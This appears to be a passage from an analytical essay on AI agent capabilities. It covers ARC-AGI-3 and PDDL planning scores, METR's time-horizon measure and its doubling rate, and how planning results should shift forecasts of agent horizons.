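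When the benchmark came out in March 2026, a month after Gemini 3.1 Pro, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. The best models could thus compete with prize-winning planners when given written rules, but failed almost completely at simple games whose rules were not written down.

Scores then rose quickly. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 100 per cent on the adapted set-up.

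The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. The settings did not change the model itself, so much of what had looked like poor reasoning or planning was a memory problem.

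The way GPT-6 Astra played gives more support to the third premise. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. In effect, it wrote its own domain description and then used it to plan. On 96 per cent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

However, a correct model of the rules is not enough. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 play the 25 public games under four policies for building a Python simulator of each game. The agent scored 88.5 out of 100 on a measure of efficiency relative to people when it could ask a second agent to build or repair the simulator. When the system repaired the simulator automatically after every wrong prediction, the simulator became much more accurate, but the agent scored only 83.1. Each policy was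 run only once, so the difference in scores could be due to chance. But *Tycho* also points out that a simulator can reproduce every observed change without identifying the goal, and that the agent has to judge when the simulator is worth consulting.

Newer models now do so well on the public games that scores on them no longer distinguish these policies. GPT-6.2 Sol got a perfect score on them for about $31, compared with $2,986 for Claude Opus 5 less than four months earlier. The games have been public since March, so later models may have seen them in training. ARC Prize's own scores are better evidence because they come from a semi-private set.

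### When facts are missing

Agents in ARC-AGI-3 aren't told the rules, but many other agents know the rules of their environment and lack facts about its current state. Suppose a household robot has to put a mug in a cupboard but has not yet seen a mug. A classical planner treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so it finds no plan.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, get around this by adding a placeholder for the missing object and an action for checking each place where it might be. The cost of checking a place depends on its relevance score s, which runs from 0 to 1 and comes from comparing text about the goal with text about the place:

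cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − s).

If the kitchen counter has a relevance of 0.6 and the bathroom shelf 0.1, checking them carries penalties of 1 and 5 respectively, so the planner tends to try the counter first. The system carries out only the first action of each plan, records what it observes and plans again. If the mug is not on the counter, it rules out the counter.

One system combines an unmodified Fast Downward planner with a small language model that translates observations into facts and planned actions into commands. On three sets of text-based tasks, it completed more tasks in fewer steps than agents that relied on a language model alone. The improvement came from keeping the planner's description of the world up to date, not from better search. Writing long plans from a complete PDDL file does not show that a language model can keep such a description up to date.

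### When the goal is vague

Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness in November 2026. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In both cases, the hard part was judging what would count as a good result, whereas a PDDL task defines this in its goal line.

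OpenAI's figures on its own research show that agents' performance varies widely between tasks, even within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. Programs can often test such software automatically, so the agents' failures cannot all be due to a lack of checkable answers.

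### METR's time horizons

The most common measure of progress in agents is METR's time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, the probability of completing a task that takes people time t is

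p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

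A long horizon also does not imply high reliability. With h = 40 hours and β = 1, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of success on ten-hour tasks, but a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks.

METR published the newest estimates on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Older measurements fit this pace. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Growing from 110 minutes to 40 hours by early September 2026 takes about 4.4 doublings,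 or one every 3.7 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

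*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What limits agents

In March 2025, there was a good case that planning was the main limit on AI agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

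Carrying out a series of actions takes more than planning, though. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. The competition tasks hardly test adaptation, because a model gets no feedback before it submits its plan. A model could therefore get much better at recovering from failed actions without solving any more of the 360 tasks.

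An agent that plans poorly can also call a classical planner, as long as it can describe the problem correctly. Writing a correct description, remembering earlier observations and recognising a good result are harder to hand over to a tool. These look like larger obstacles than finding a sequence of actions in a known world, based on the 2026 evidence from ARC-AGI-3 and ordinary work.

### A common cause

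Planning scores and time horizons rose over the same period. On PlanBench, the large jump came with o1-preview in September 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) later revised its task suite and put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 197 days since 2019. On the competition tasks, the scores of Google's models rose from 161 to 245 between June 2025 and February 2026. At METR's recent rate, horizons would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

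Planning and agent scores may have risen at around the same time because better planning makes better agents, but a common cause could also explain it. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an answer is right. A validator can do this for plans, a test suite for code and an answer key for mathematics. Training on such problems could improve both planning and agent scores even if neither ability helped the other.

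Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this explanation. It found faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, in which models work without external tools. Developers had not focused reinforcement learning on that set-up. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure.

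If AI companies train their models on PDDL tasks, planning scores could rise without any improvement in agents. The small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained solved no problems outside its training domains.

### How much separate benchmarks share

If most benchmarks reflect one general ability, a planning score can predict an agent's performance even when planning is not the reason for that performance. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared METR's time horizons with an aggregate score from many benchmarks. The aggregate explained 97.7 per cent of the variation in horizons across 14 reasoning models.

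Part of this close fit is unavoidable, because both measures rise with almost every new release and any two quantities that grow over time will correlate. A stricter test would be whether models that score higher than expected for their release date also have longer horizons than expected.

The result nevertheless suggests that planning scores add little information once other results are available. Among those 14 models, the aggregate leaves only 2.3 per cent of the variation unexplained. Nobody appears to have tested whether planning scores explain any of that remainder, and the seven models in the competition study are too few for a convincing answer. Planning may also involve more than one ability, as Huang and colleagues found when they analysed questions about plans.

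Even a strong correlation does not make gains comparable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The same is true of coverage on the competition tasks.

### Earlier predictions

Kambhampati's group argued that language models cannot plan on their own, which did not imply that agents would fail. Coding agents, which write code, run tests and revise, resemble the group's LLM-Modulo proposal.

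In September 2024, o1-preview solved only 24 per cent of Blocksworld tasks with plans of 20 to 40 actions. Concluding from this that agents would be confined to short tasks for years would have been a poor forecast. Two years later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

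The low scores were a reasonable description of agents at the time. In March 2025, METR still considered agents unable to handle even remote executive assistance reliably. But it would have been wrong to treat this weakness as a limit on later models, since DeepSeek R1 more than doubled o1-preview's score within months.

Forecasts based on agents' own results did better, though they also tended to be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which matched her 80th percentile but was less than twice her median.

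The optimistic inference has a mixed record too. Horizons kept growing after Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the planners, but the much stronger models of November still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, predicted this pattern in September in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where answers can be verified.

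Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios are doubtful, because he infers the benchmark horizons from a general capability index and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But even if the ratios are several times too high, the gap is still large.

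### Using planning scores in a forecast

A forecaster should start from direct measurements of agents and use planning scores only for small adjustments. Suppose the forecast is for the longest 50 per cent horizon of any public model at the end of June 2027. Starting from 40 hours in early September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives a median of about 270 hours. Cotra's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, but the outcome was near the top of her range, so a standard deviation of one full doubling is safer. That puts the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 150 and 480 hours.

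Now suppose a new model solves 330 of the 360 competition tasks, when the forecaster expected 280 with a standard deviation of 25. The result is two standard deviations better than expected. If surprises in planning scores and in the logarithm of the horizon follow a joint normal distribution, the median should move by

r × z × s doublings,

where r is the correlation between the two surprises, z is the size of the planning surprise in standard deviations and s is the standard deviation of the horizon forecast in doublings.

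If the forecaster already knows the model's scores on other benchmarks, r should be low, perhaps 0.1. The shift is then 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 doublings, which raises the median from 270 to 310 hours, the same as moving the forecast forward by three weeks. If the planning score were the only result for the new model, r would be higher because the score would also serve as a measure of general ability. With r = 0.5, the median would double to 540 hours, but most of that shift should disappear once better evidence arrived.

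The next table shows the same calculation for other results that are two standard deviations better than expected. The correlations are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Surprisingly good result | Assumed r | New median | Forecast moves forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 360 competition tasks | 0.1 | 310 hours | 3 weeks |
| Complete plans in many newly invented domains | 0.2 | 360 hours | 6 weeks |
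| Unfamiliar games with unstated rules, standard set-up | 0.3 | 410 hours | 9 weeks |
| The new model's own time horizon | 0.7 | 710 hours | 5 months |

Scores on newly invented domains deserve more weight than scores on familiar ones because models can't rely on remembered strategies. Scores on games with unstated rules deserve even more weight because these games also test exploration and memory. Among the competition domains, a gain in Sokoban would be more informative than a gain in Spanner, where GPT-5 already had a perfect score.

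Disappointing results should lower the forecast by similar amounts, but only after the forecaster has checked the test conditions. A low score may come from a short token limit, little reasoning or a set-up that discards the model's earlier work. A model that fails only because its plans are too long to write out may still do well as an agent that can run code. Failure in new domains where planners still succeed would be more worrying, because the model's earlier scores would then be weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar work.

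These adjustments apply to horizons on well-specified tasks with automatic scoring. Planning scores should change forecasts of reliable agents in ordinary jobs even less, because those jobs also involve unclear goals and missing information. For those forecasts, a model that met Epoch's standard for employees across a wide range of tasks would be far stronger evidence than one that solved all 360 planning tasks.
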